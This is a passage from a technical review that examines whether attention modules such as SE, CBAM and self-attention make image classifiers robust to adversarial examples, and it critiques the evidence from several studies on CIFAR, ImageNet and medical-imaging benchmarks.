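A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5 in either direction. Under attack, the correlation falls to −0.2, and a classifier that relies on the feature does worse than one that ignores it. The standard training loss depends only on the first condition, so a network learns non-robust features along with robust ones.

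Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing the training images. They replaced each image with an unrelated one, after adjusting the unrelated image's pixels until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both just before its output layer. The new images therefore contained mainly the features that a robust network uses. Standard training on them produced a classifier with good accuracy and substantial robustness on the ordinary test set. When the researchers used a non-robust network to make the images, the classifier had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

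They also built training sets in which only non-robust features could help. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it with that class, so the labels look wrong to a person. Networks trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly when the chosen class was random, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. When the chosen class depended on the original one (every cat labelled as a dog, say), accuracy was 43.7%, even though the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong class. The perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

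A gate that closed the channels carrying non-robust features would remove those features inside the network, roughly as Ilyas and colleagues removed them from the training images. Some defence modules are designed to do this, based on the observation that attacks activate channels that unperturbed images seldom use. But the right channels are hard to identify. For their CIFAR-10 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to separate robust features from non-robust ones. Standard training provides no such information, and it rewards a gate for opening to any predictive feature, including a non-robust one. Adversarial training penalises reliance on features that an attacker can reverse, so a gate trained that way is more likely to learn to suppress them.

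Even then, a channel may not correspond to a single kind of feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of objects that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Closing a channel that carries such features would discard useful information about the object along with the weakness. Some adversarial examples may also not involve non-robust features, so suppressing those features would not prevent them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist.

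### Averaging and noise

A second argument for gates is that an SE block computes them from channel averages, and averaging reduces random noise. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every position of an $H \times W$ channel, the noise in the channel's average has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{HW}$. On an 8 × 8 map this is 0.0125, so the gate barely changes.

An attacker can coordinate the noise across positions. Raising all 64 positions by 0.1 raises the average by 0.1, eight times as much as typical random noise. This ratio is $\sqrt{HW}$, so a larger map gives better protection against random noise but no extra protection against an aligned perturbation. Attackers control pixels rather than feature maps, and the earlier layers determine whether they can produce such a uniform shift within the budget. But if that shift would increase the loss, a gradient attack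 will push the pixels toward it.

CBAM also uses the maximum of each channel, which doesn't have the same protection. An attacker can raise the maximum by 0.1 by changing a single position. Even random, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the maximum of a flat 8 × 8 map by about 0.23 on average.

### The path through the gate

Let $u$ be a feature, $s(u)$ its gate and $y = s(u) \cdot u$ the output. By the product rule, a small change $du$ in the feature changes the output by

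$$dy = s\,du + u\,ds$$

The first term is the direct path, in which the gate scales the perturbation just as it scales the feature. The second term arises because the gate itself responds to the perturbation. A gate below 1 does not necessarily weaken an attack, because it shrinks the first term but not necessarily the second.

For example, if every position in an 8 × 8 channel holds the value 1, the average $z$ is also 1, and the gate $\sigma(4z - 4)$ starts at 0.5. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.25 and the gate weight is 4, so the gate changes by about 0.25 × 4 = 1 times the change in the average. An aligned perturbation of 0.1 at every position then changes the output by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 directly and by about 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 through the gate. The total is about 0.15 (0.159 when computed exactly), compared with 0.1 without the module. Independent noise of size 0.1 still changes the output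 at a typical position by about 0.05 directly, but by only about 0.0125 through the gate.

The outcome depends on how far open the gate is before the attack. In the table, the gate weight is still 4 and the aligned perturbation is still 0.1, but other constants replace the −4 to vary the starting gate. The last column is the total change divided by the channel's output before the attack.

| Gate before the attack | Direct change | Change through the gate | Total | Relative change |
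|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.126 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 46% |

A nearly closed gate reduces the perturbation to less than half of what it would be without a module, but it reduces the channel's ordinary content even more, so the relative change is the largest of the four. The relative change matters more if the later layers have learned to amplify the weakened channel, and the absolute change matters more if they treat the channel as unimportant. Huang and colleagues found that an extra skip connection around the SE block restored robustness. This connection changes the output to $u + s \cdot u$, which reduces the relative change from 30% to about 17% in the example with a gate of 0.5.

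The second term can also work against the attacker. If the gate weight were −2 instead of 4, and the gate again started at 0.5, the gate would fall by 0.05 as the channel rose by 0.1, and the two terms would cancel almost exactly. A gate that turns down an unusually active channel therefore stabilises it. Training, rather than the form of the SE block, determines whether the weights have this sign.

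In a real block, each gate depends on the averages of all the channels. For small changes,

$$ds_c = s_c(1-s_c)\sum_k w_{ck}\,dz_k$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the combined weight from channel $k$ to gate $c$ through the two small layers. An attacker can therefore move a gate without touching the channel it controls. If 64 channels each have a combined weight of 0.5 or −0.5, shifting every average by only 0.01 in the harmful direction moves a half-open gate by 0.08. The narrow hidden layer does limit this control. With 64 channels and a reduction ratio of 16, all the gates depend on just four hidden units, so the attacker cannot set each gate separately.

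Some perturbations leave the gates unchanged. If half the positions of a channel rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the channel's average stays the same, so every SE gate does too, and the block only rescales the perturbation. An attacker with access to the gradients can either change the gates or leave them as they are, depending on which increases the loss more. But in the example with a gate of 0.5, an attack that treated the gate as a constant would calculate a sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 1.5.

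### Limits on sensitivity

Mathematicians describe the greatest sensitivity of a function by its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than $L$ times that amount. Convolutions and the usual activation functions all have finite constants. A gate that one channel controls for another does not. Consider

$$f(u_1, u_2) = u_1\,\sigma(w u_2), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_2} = w\,u_1\,\sigma'(w u_2)$$

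At $u_2 = 0$ the derivative is $w u_1/4$, which grows without limit as $u_1$ grows, so no single bound on the sensitivity holds for all inputs.

The problem disappears if the features stay within a fixed range. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) gives the general rule for a product of bounded functions $a$ and $b$, writing $\|a\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute value of $a$:

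$$L(ab) \le \|a\|_\infty L(b) + \|b\|_\infty L(a)$$

The sigmoid never exceeds 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 1/4, so if $|u_1| \le R$, the gated feature has a Lipschitz constant of at most $|w|R/4 + 1$. For $w = 4$ and $R = 10$, this is 11. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) proves a bound for a similar case, networks that square their features, when inputs stay within a fixed range. It notes that most applications meet this condition, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to a trained network with SE blocks. Its weights are fixed and its inputs are bounded, so its features are bounded too, and its Lipschitz constant on real images is finite, though possibly very large.

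The result for self-attention is similar. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard form, which compares positions by dot products, has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each position holds a single number. If position $i$ holds 0, its dot product with every other position is also 0, so it gives all positions equal weight and its output is their average. The derivative of that output with respect to $x_i$ is

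$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $a$ comes from the learned weights. With $a = 1$ and positions holding 0, 1 and −1, the derivative is 1. With 0, 10 and −10 it is 67, and with 0, 100 and −100 it is about 6,667. The more spread out the other positions are, the faster a small change in $x_i$ shifts the weight from one to another.

The constant is again finite when the inputs are bounded, and the normalisation layers in transformers bound them. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for $n$ positions with bounded inputs, the constant grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth of only about $n^{1/4}$ on real text, but they also constructed inputs on which it reached $\sqrt{n}$. Measurements on ordinary data can therefore understate what an attacker can do. Kim and colleagues also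 designed a version of self-attention whose constant is finite even for unbounded inputs. It compares positions by distance instead of dot product and uses the same weights for both sides of the comparison.

### What a bound implies about robust accuracy

A small enough Lipschitz constant does guarantee robustness. If every class score changes by at most $L\varepsilon$, the gap between two scores changes by at most $2L\varepsilon$. As *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states the condition, no $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction if

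$$\varepsilon < \frac{\text{margin}}{2L}$$

For a margin of 2 and a budget of 8/255, $L$ would have to be below about 32. The simplest way to bound the constant of a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but this bound quickly becomes much larger than 32. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a product of about 3,300, which guarantees robustness only up to a budget of 0.0003. The true constant may be far smaller than the product, but computing it exactly is intractable for large networks.

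A large Lipschitz constant does not imply low robust accuracy. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets out the steps needed to infer low robust accuracy from large layer norms. The norms would have to produce a large global constant, the constant would have to mean high sensitivity near actual images, and that sensitivity would have to be enough to change predictions. The first step can fail, because large layer norms need not produce a large global constant. A robust classifier can also have an arbitrarily large constant. For example, scaling up the logits scales up the constant by the same factor without changing any prediction. A network can also be very steep in regions between the classes where no images lie.

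Some activation functions contain a simple gate, so they provide an experimental check. The function $x\,\sigma(\alpha x)$ multiplies a value by a gate computed from that same value, and $\alpha$ sets the gate's steepness. *LipsFormer* (2023) gives the function's Lipschitz constant as about 1.10 for $\alpha = 1.702$. The derivative depends only on the product $\alpha x$, so the constant is the same for every positive $\alpha$. Robust accuracy varies with $\alpha$ even though the constant does not. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with different activation functions. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.08% for Swish, which has $\alpha = 1$, and 54.79% with $\alpha = 14$, but values above about 20 reduced it again. They attribute the pattern to the function's maximum curvature, $\alpha/2$, arguing that too little makes the network nearly linear and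 too much makes the training loss harder to generalise from. Their gates act on single values, so the best steepness for an SE block could be quite different.

The lack of a global bound is therefore weak evidence against SE or self-attention. It shows that a large sensitivity is possible, but experiments are still needed to measure how large it is on real images, relative to the margin.

### A noise-cancelling design

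Differential attention, a variant of self-attention, offers a more direct test of whether suppressing noise makes a network robust. The layer, inspired by noise-cancelling headphones, computes two attention maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and uses the difference $A_1 - \lambda A_2$ to cancel the weight that both maps give to irrelevant content.

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the subtraction cancels only changes that the two maps share. Let $\rho$ be the size of the gradient of $A_2$ relative to that of $A_1$, and $\theta$ the angle between the gradients. Then

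$$\|\nabla(A_1 - \lambda A_2)\| = \|\nabla A_1\|\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2\rho^2 - 2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}$$

With the default $\lambda = 0.8$ and gradients of equal size, the factor is 0.2 if the gradients point the same way, about 1.28 if they are at right angles, and 1.8 if they are opposed. As with the SE gate, the mechanism removes one kind of disturbance but amplifies another, which an attacker can look for. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposed gradients, because the subtraction sharpens the result most when one map rises where the other falls. They found that opposed gradients were common in trained networks, especially those with a single attention layer.

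They then attacked small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after standard training. With one attention layer, attacks succeeded more often against differential attention than against ordinary self-attention. At a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD changed 40.7% of predictions when the subtraction weight $\lambda$ started at 0.5, 85.0% when it started at 0.8, and 41.6% when it started at 0.95. Under the formula, sensitivity should keep rising with $\lambda$ when the gradients are opposed, so something else must have changed in the networks with the strongest subtraction. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that these networks cancelled too much.

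The result also depended on depth. At 1/255, adding layers of differential attention made attacks less successful, until the networks were more robust than ordinary transformers, but at 4/255 attacks succeeded against both most of the time. Takahashi and colleagues try to prove that the advantage switches at a certain depth because each layer cancels some of the remaining noise. Their proof equates two bounds of the form $a^D$ and $b^D$, where $D$ is the depth. For positive $a$ and $b$, these are equal only if $a = b$, in which case they are equal at every depth, so there can be no switch and the effect of depth seen in the experiments remains unexplained.

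Their estimates of the local Lipschitz constant also don't track robustness. The average estimate per layer rose with depth, while attacks at 1/255 became less successful. This may be partly because they estimated the constant from random noise, which can miss most of the effect of an aligned perturbation, as in the 8 × 8 example.

The disadvantage of differential attention was smaller on larger pretrained models. It made the image-text model CLIP more vulnerable on photographs from the COCO dataset, but the difference on ImageNet was slight. All of these models are transformers, and neither SE nor CBAM subtracts one map from another, so the numbers do not apply to convolutional gates. They are still evidence against the assumption that a module designed to suppress irrelevant content will also suppress an attack.

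### Heat maps and robustness

Papers on attention modules often support that assumption with heat maps. If the map covers the object more neatly when the network has the module, the reader may conclude that the module has made the network harder to fool. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (Wu, Sang and colleagues, 2022) provides data that can test this inference. The network in that paper, InceptionV3, has no attention module. Its "attention" is a heat map computed after the fact by Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by its gradient for a class and adds the channels up.

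The experiment used the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that the network classified correctly. Each image was attacked with a single gradient step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Overlap between the heat map and the bounding box around the object was measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It averaged 0.647 for the 74.1% of images on which the attack succeeded and 0.701 for the rest. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 images with an overlap below 0.5.

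A poor map thus goes with somewhat greater vulnerability. But these figures also imply that the attack succeeded on about 72.5% of the images with an overlap of 0.5 or more. Under this one-step attack on a network with standard training, a map that mostly covered the object lowered the chance of being fooled by only about ten percentage points. A stronger attack would probably have reduced the difference further.

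Object size may account for some of the ten points. Wu and colleagues set the heat map's area equal to that of the bounding box. If the box fills 80% of the image, the overlap is at least 0.6 wherever the map falls, while the overlap for a small object can easily be low. Images with large objects may be harder to attack for reasons unrelated to which part of the image the network uses, and the comparison does not control for object size.

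Wu and colleagues also measured how much the maps shift under attack. They divided each map into an 8 × 8 grid and compared the five strongest cells before and after the attack. The overlap was 0.393 when the attack succeeded and 0.574 when it failed, and LIME, a different method of drawing the maps, showed the same pattern. They propose that attacks work by shifting the network's focus away from the object, and they designed a training loss that penalises such shifts. The data would fit equally well if the error caused the shift, because Grad-CAM builds its maps from the network's features and gradients, and a successful attack changes both.

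Ilyas and colleagues give a more basic reason for caution. As long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation of its decisions cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. A heat map shows where a feature is on a coarse grid, but not which pattern the network detected there. A classifier that recognises dogs by a fragile detail of the nose and one that recognises the whole face would both produce a map centred on the face.

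## Small comparisons with and without attention

One way to test whether an attention module makes a network harder to fool is to attack two networks that differ only in the module. This is more direct than examining heat maps, which cannot answer the question. Several small studies make this comparison, or something close to it, mostly on networks given standard training.

### ResNet-50 with and without CBAM

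Agrawal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without CBAM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes). They expected CBAM to help on all three. They attacked the networks using FGSM with budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, and PGD with a budget of 0.2 and steps of 0.01. Even the smallest FGSM budget, about 13/255, is well above the usual 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack, in per cent.

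| Dataset | Network | No attack | FGSM, 0.05 | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 83.03 | 13.57 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBAM | 80.40 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.20 | 13.40 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBAM | 75.69 | 19.29 | 12.60 | 6.59 | 2.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 89.89 | 42.42 | 4.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CBAM | 92.73 | 17.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

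Under FGSM, the network with CBAM did far worse on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and somewhat better on CIFAR-100. But much of the difference on the first two datasets comes from the weakness of FGSM. If PGD starts from the original image, five steps of 0.01 move a pixel value by at most 0.05, so five-step PGD and FGSM at 0.05 are limited to the same set of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the plain network kept 13.57% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.02% under PGD, or two of 10,000 test images, so its lead over the network with CBAM fell from 13.2 points to 0.02. On Fashion-MNIST, the lead fell from 24.8 points to 4.3 and disappeared with ten steps, which can move a pixel value by up to 0.1.

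On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the network with CBAM under FGSM rose from 0.37% at a budget of 0.05 to 6.85% at 0.3. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. But FGSM always moves each pixel value by the full budget, so it can overshoot the region where the network is wrong. At 0.3 both networks scored slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the FGSM curves at large budgets mostly show how the networks respond to badly distorted images.

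On the ten-class datasets, neither network was robust, and the plain one was only slightly harder to attack. These results show that adding CBAM to a network with standard training is not enough to protect it at budgets of this size.

### Does the number of classes matter?

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain why CIFAR-100 differed from the other two datasets. Three datasets are too few to establish this. If a coin toss decided which network did better on each dataset, the same network would do better on both ten-class datasets and worse on CIFAR-100 a quarter of the time.

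The datasets also differ in the number of training images per class: CIFAR-100 has 500, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 and Fashion-MNIST has 6,000. The networks may not have been equally well trained, either. The plain ResNet-50 reached 77.2% on CIFAR-100 but only 83.03% on CIFAR-10, a much easier task on which the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues reached 95.3%.

The transfer attacks in the same study fit the explanation poorly. Agrawal and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and tested them on both versions of ResNet-50. After five steps of PGD, the network with CBAM did better on CIFAR-10, keeping 24.2% accuracy against 16.4% for the network without it. On Fashion-MNIST, which also has ten classes, it did much worse, with 39.8% against 62.4%.

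The CIFAR-10 results in that comparison are doubtful, though, because the tables of white-box and transfer results report different accuracies without an attack. The white-box table gives 83.03% for the plain network and 80.40% with CBAM. The transfer table gives 74.22% and 72.55% for the same two targets when VGG-16 is the source, and exactly 74.52% for both when each is the source for the other. Agrawal and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have used different training runs, or there may be copying errors. For the other two datasets, the accuracies without an attack agree between the tables.

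A better test would change only the labels. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, so an experimenter could train both networks once with the fine labels and once with the broad ones. If the number of classes matters, CBAM's advantage should shrink with the broad labels.

### Re-reading the CIFAR-100 advantage

On CIFAR-100, the network with CBAM kept 12.6% accuracy after five steps of PGD, while the plain network's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Agrawal and colleagues consider this convincing evidence that CBAM made the network much more robust. The result could also be a sign of gradient masking, in which the attack does poorly because the gradients it follows are unreliable.

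Under PGD, the error rate of the network with CBAM rose from 87.4% at five steps to 93.41% at ten and 97.16% at twenty. With steps of 0.01, extra steps also let the attack move further from the original image, so the rise alone doesn't show that the shorter attacks were unfinished. It is more useful to compare attacks that can move the same distance. The table gives the accuracy of the network with CBAM, in per cent, under two white-box attacks and under FGSM examples transferred from two other networks. The PGD figures are for 5, 10 and 20 steps.

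| Greatest change per pixel value | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | FGSM from plain ResNet-50 | FGSM from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.29 | 12.60 | 18.30 | 15.74 |
| 0.10 | 5.43 | 6.59 | 5.63 | 5.16 |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 2.84 | 1.37 | 1.42 |

Against the network with attention, FGSM did more damage than PGD at 0.10 and 0.20, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Against the plain network, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, and at 0.10 it reduced accuracy to zero while FGSM left 4.2%. PGD therefore worked properly on the plain network but less well on the one with attention, which inflated the difference between them.

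At 0.05, the transferred examples did more damage than white-box FGSM, which used the gradients of the network with CBAM. The difference for examples from the plain ResNet-50, 18.3% against 19.29%, is less than two standard errors if the two measurements are treated as independent samples of 10,000 images. The difference for examples from VGG-16 is 3.55 points, more than six standard errors, even though VGG-16 has a quite different architecture.

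The masking cannot have been complete, since white-box PGD at 0.05 reduced accuracy to 12.6%, lower than any of the transferred FGSM examples did. Its cause is unclear. CBAM's sigmoid gates may have saturated, or the network may have had very large logits, which would weaken the cross-entropy gradient even if the gates had not saturated. Running PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss would help distinguish these explanations.

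The advantage almost disappeared when both networks were tested on PGD examples generated with VGG-16. After 5 steps, accuracy was 28.3% for the plain network and 28.5% for the one with CBAM. After 20 steps, it was 10.3% and 11.5%. CBAM may still have given a little real protection on CIFAR-100, but the 12-point lead appeared only when the attack used the gradients of the network with CBAM.

### MobileNets and other whole families

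Training matched pairs takes time, so some researchers instead compare existing networks with and without attention modules. MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 are compact networks for phones, and only MobileNetV3 has SE blocks. In *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) attacked pretrained versions of both with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, that every network in their study classified correctly. The average success rate across the attacks was 97.63% against MobileNetV2, 92.27% against the small MobileNetV3 and 91.10% against the large one.

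Juraev and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to SE, which they say emphasises informative features and suppresses irrelevant ones. They also credit hard-swish, an approximation to the Swish activation function that takes less computation, and improved batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. They did not test any of these changes separately. The activation function alone could plausibly produce a difference of this size. Changing only the steepness of a Swish-like function moved robust accuracy by more than six points in the adversarially trained networks of Yu and colleagues.

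The layout of the network changed too. In *RobustART*, a benchmark of 49 architectures on ImageNet, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) class MobileNetV2 as a lightweight design and MobileNetV3 as a product of architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs. They trained their networks with the same settings, which removes training differences as a confounder but does not separate the effect of the SE blocks from that of everything else the search changed.

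Averaging the three attacks makes the result harder to interpret. The average difference of 5.4 points between MobileNetV2 and the small MobileNetV3 could come entirely from one attack, with a gap of about 16 points under that attack and none under the other two. A gap that size would be much weaker evidence under FGSM than under PGD.

The same study contains a better comparison, though of a different component. Juraev and colleagues attacked four sizes of VGG with and without batch normalisation, which adds only a few thousand parameters to networks of more than 130 million. Batch normalisation raised the success rate by 3.93 points under FGSM, 0.63 under PGD and 1.80 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. This makes it odd to count better batch normalisation among the reasons for MobileNetV3's robustness, and it shows the kind of test that SE would have needed. (The experiments also appear in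 *The Impact of Model Variations on the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, a conference paper by the same researchers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.)

A family comparison can give the opposite result from a matched one. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust networks, reports that adding SE to ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.34 points. Yet EfficientNet-B3, whose blocks also contain SE, was more robust than ResNet-50. The second result alone might suggest that SE improves robustness, although SE probably reduced EfficientNet-B3's advantage. Matched experiments also differ on the effect of SE, and *Robust Principles* (2023) found that it increased robust accuracy on ImageNet.

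The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of network. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compares adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD on the usual loss, MobileNetV2 kept 44.42% accuracy and EfficientNet 45.41%. Under 20 steps of an attack based on the Carlini–Wagner loss, MobileNetV2 fell to 30.24% while EfficientNet kept 46.39%, widening the gap from one point to 16. Wide ResNet-34-10, a much larger network, fell from 44.45% to 26.58%, so its accuracy under the first attack overstated its robustness by more than 17 points.

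Differences in size also make architectures hard to compare. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), which compares 20 adversarially trained architectures, notes that they differ greatly in size and that simply making them the same size would make training collapse. Adding a single module to a fixed network largely avoids this problem, because the network grows only slightly.

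### Attention in medical image classifiers

Attention might suit medical images, since the diagnosis often depends on a small part of the image. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on three tasks: classifying skin lesions, detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, and detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. He trained ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 on each task, with and without a soft-attention block, which weights positions on a 7 × 7 map near the end of the network. He used standard training and attacked the networks with PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

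With ResNet-50, attention helped most on skin lesions. Without an attack, the plain network was slightly more accurate than the one with attention (90.5% against 88%), but it lost this lead at an attack budget of 0.00125, about a third of one colour level out of 255. At 0.01 its accuracy was zero, while the network with attention was still better than chance. On retinopathy, the plain network kept a small lead up to a budget of 0.02, after which its accuracy fell faster than that of the network with attention. On chest X-rays, it stayed one or two percentage points ahead until both networks reached 80.5% at the largest budget tested, 0.32.

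That last figure is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. A budget of 0.32 is ten times the usual one, and a network with standard training should not keep 80% of its accuracy at that budget. The attack may have failed. Or the networks may have started giving every image the same label, in which case their accuracy would equal the share of test images with that label. This would explain why both networks had the same accuracy.

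Wasserman describes the gains as up to 16% in typical conditions and up to 2,700% in extreme ones. The second figure is a relative increase, which can be very large when the plain network's accuracy is close to zero. A rise from 1% to 28%, for instance, is an increase of 2,700%.

The results for InceptionResNetV2 were less favourable for attention. The versions with and without attention performed almost identically on skin lesions and retinopathy, differing by at most 6%. On chest X-rays, the version with attention did worse than guessing at perturbation budgets above 0.00125, while the version without it remained usable at 0.005.

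The networks in each pair also differ in more than attention. In ResNet-50, Wasserman added the attention block together with max pooling and 50% dropout, which randomly sets half of the features to zero during training. The plain version had no dropout. In InceptionResNetV2, as he describes it, only the plain version had the dropout. Attention helped in ResNet-50 but not in InceptionResNetV2, so dropout might explain part of the result. Training each version with and without dropout would show whether it does.

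The heat maps from these experiments are another reason to doubt that such maps are evidence of robustness. The attention networks for chest X-rays produced the most focused maps, often with a single important region. Yet this was the task on which attention gave ResNet-50 no advantage and made InceptionResNetV2 clearly more vulnerable.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Attention Integrated Transfer Learning*, Obaid and Alazawi (2025) added channel and spatial attention to MobileNetV2 and trained it to classify lung CT scans as normal, benign or malignant. Their dataset had 3,451 images, and they included adversarial examples in the training. With a variant of FGSM, accuracy was 86% on unperturbed scans and 78% on attacked ones. With a seven-step PGD attack, it was 95% and 86%. The loss of accuracy was nine points with PGD and eight with the FGSM variant, although they describe the PGD loss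 as smaller.

Their PGD attack limits the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, to 4/255. This is much stricter than an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the usual input for MobileNetV2, has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally by an amount $d$, the norm is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\; d \approx 388\,d$$

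so $d$ can be at most about 0.00004, or one hundredth of a colour level. Under the $\ell_\infty$ version, every value could change by four levels. Keeping 86% under such a small perturbation says little about the budgets common elsewhere.

Obaid and Alazawi report that attention saved up to 9% in performance compared with models without it. They do not say in the abstract whether this figure is for attacked or unperturbed scans, or how closely the models without attention matched theirs. The individual accuracies all come from networks with attention, so they cannot be used to resolve this.

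Researchers have also claimed that attention helps with radar images. However, Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) tested only random noise in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, so their results don't show whether attention improves adversarial robustness.

### A skin-lesion benchmark with parts of AutoAttack

Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan (2025) used stronger attacks in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They trained five networks to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions, using 2,637 images for training and 660 for testing. They trained each network once with standard training and once with adversarial training at 2/255, and tested both versions at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. After standard training, ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, had 12.73% accuracy under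 the strongest attack, and the other four had 0.3% or less. The table gives the results after adversarial training, in per cent.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack (two parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.15 | 82.73 | 66.21 | 27.88 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.15 | 85.61 | 64.70 | 46.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15 | 66.36 | 19.85 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52 | 80.76 | 46.06 | 7.42 |
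| ConvNeXt | 82.27 | 81.21 | 78.64 | 73.79 |

Neethunath and colleagues call the final test AutoAttack, but it contained only APGD on the cross-entropy loss and Square Attack. They may have left out the DLR loss because it needs a third logit, which a two-class classifier does not have. They could still have used FAB or the Carlini–Wagner loss, which needs only two logits. Without either, networks with very large logits may look more robust than they are.

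Some figures in the table cannot be robust accuracies. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy without an attack. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 60.15% on unperturbed images and 82.73% under FGSM. A known cause of such results is label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a network trained on such perturbations can learn to recognise the label from them. PGD also uses the correct label, and ResNet-50 was again more accurate under PGD than without an attack.

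Adversarial training also seems to have failed for some of the networks. The adversarially trained EfficientNet-B2 scored 46.52% on unperturbed images, which is worse than always answering "benign", since about 55% of the images are benign. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that networks designed for mobile devices are exceptionally hard to defend, and they suspect the cause is a type of convolution that these networks use to save computation. But each network had only one run, and at least one run went badly wrong, so poor training settings could explain the results equally well.

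The benchmark has no two networks that differ only in attention, so it cannot show what an attention module does. EfficientNet-B2 has SE blocks and did very poorly, while ConvNeXt has no SE or CBAM and clearly did best. These results are weak evidence that SE harms robustness, and MobileNetV3's result is equally weak evidence that it helps.

### What one pair of networks can show

A matched pair of networks, one with attention and one without, can refute a general claim, such as that CBAM protects any network with standard training. Showing that attention improves robustness is harder, because the attack may have been too weak, and even a real advantage might be specific to that network.

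Puhan and Priya give some idea of how much the choice of network matters, although they measured only ordinary accuracy. They added CBAM to five networks, trained them all on the same CIFAR-100 images, and started the versions with and without CBAM from the same initial weights. Besides the small loss for ResNet-18 and the larger gain for ResNet-50, they measured gains of 0.15 points for ResNet-20, 1.27 for ResNet-56 and 1.22 for MobileNetV2. A study of a single network could therefore have found either harm or a clear benefit, depending on whether it used ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. The effect on robust accuracy may well vary at least as much, as it did between Wasserman's two networks on chest X-rays.

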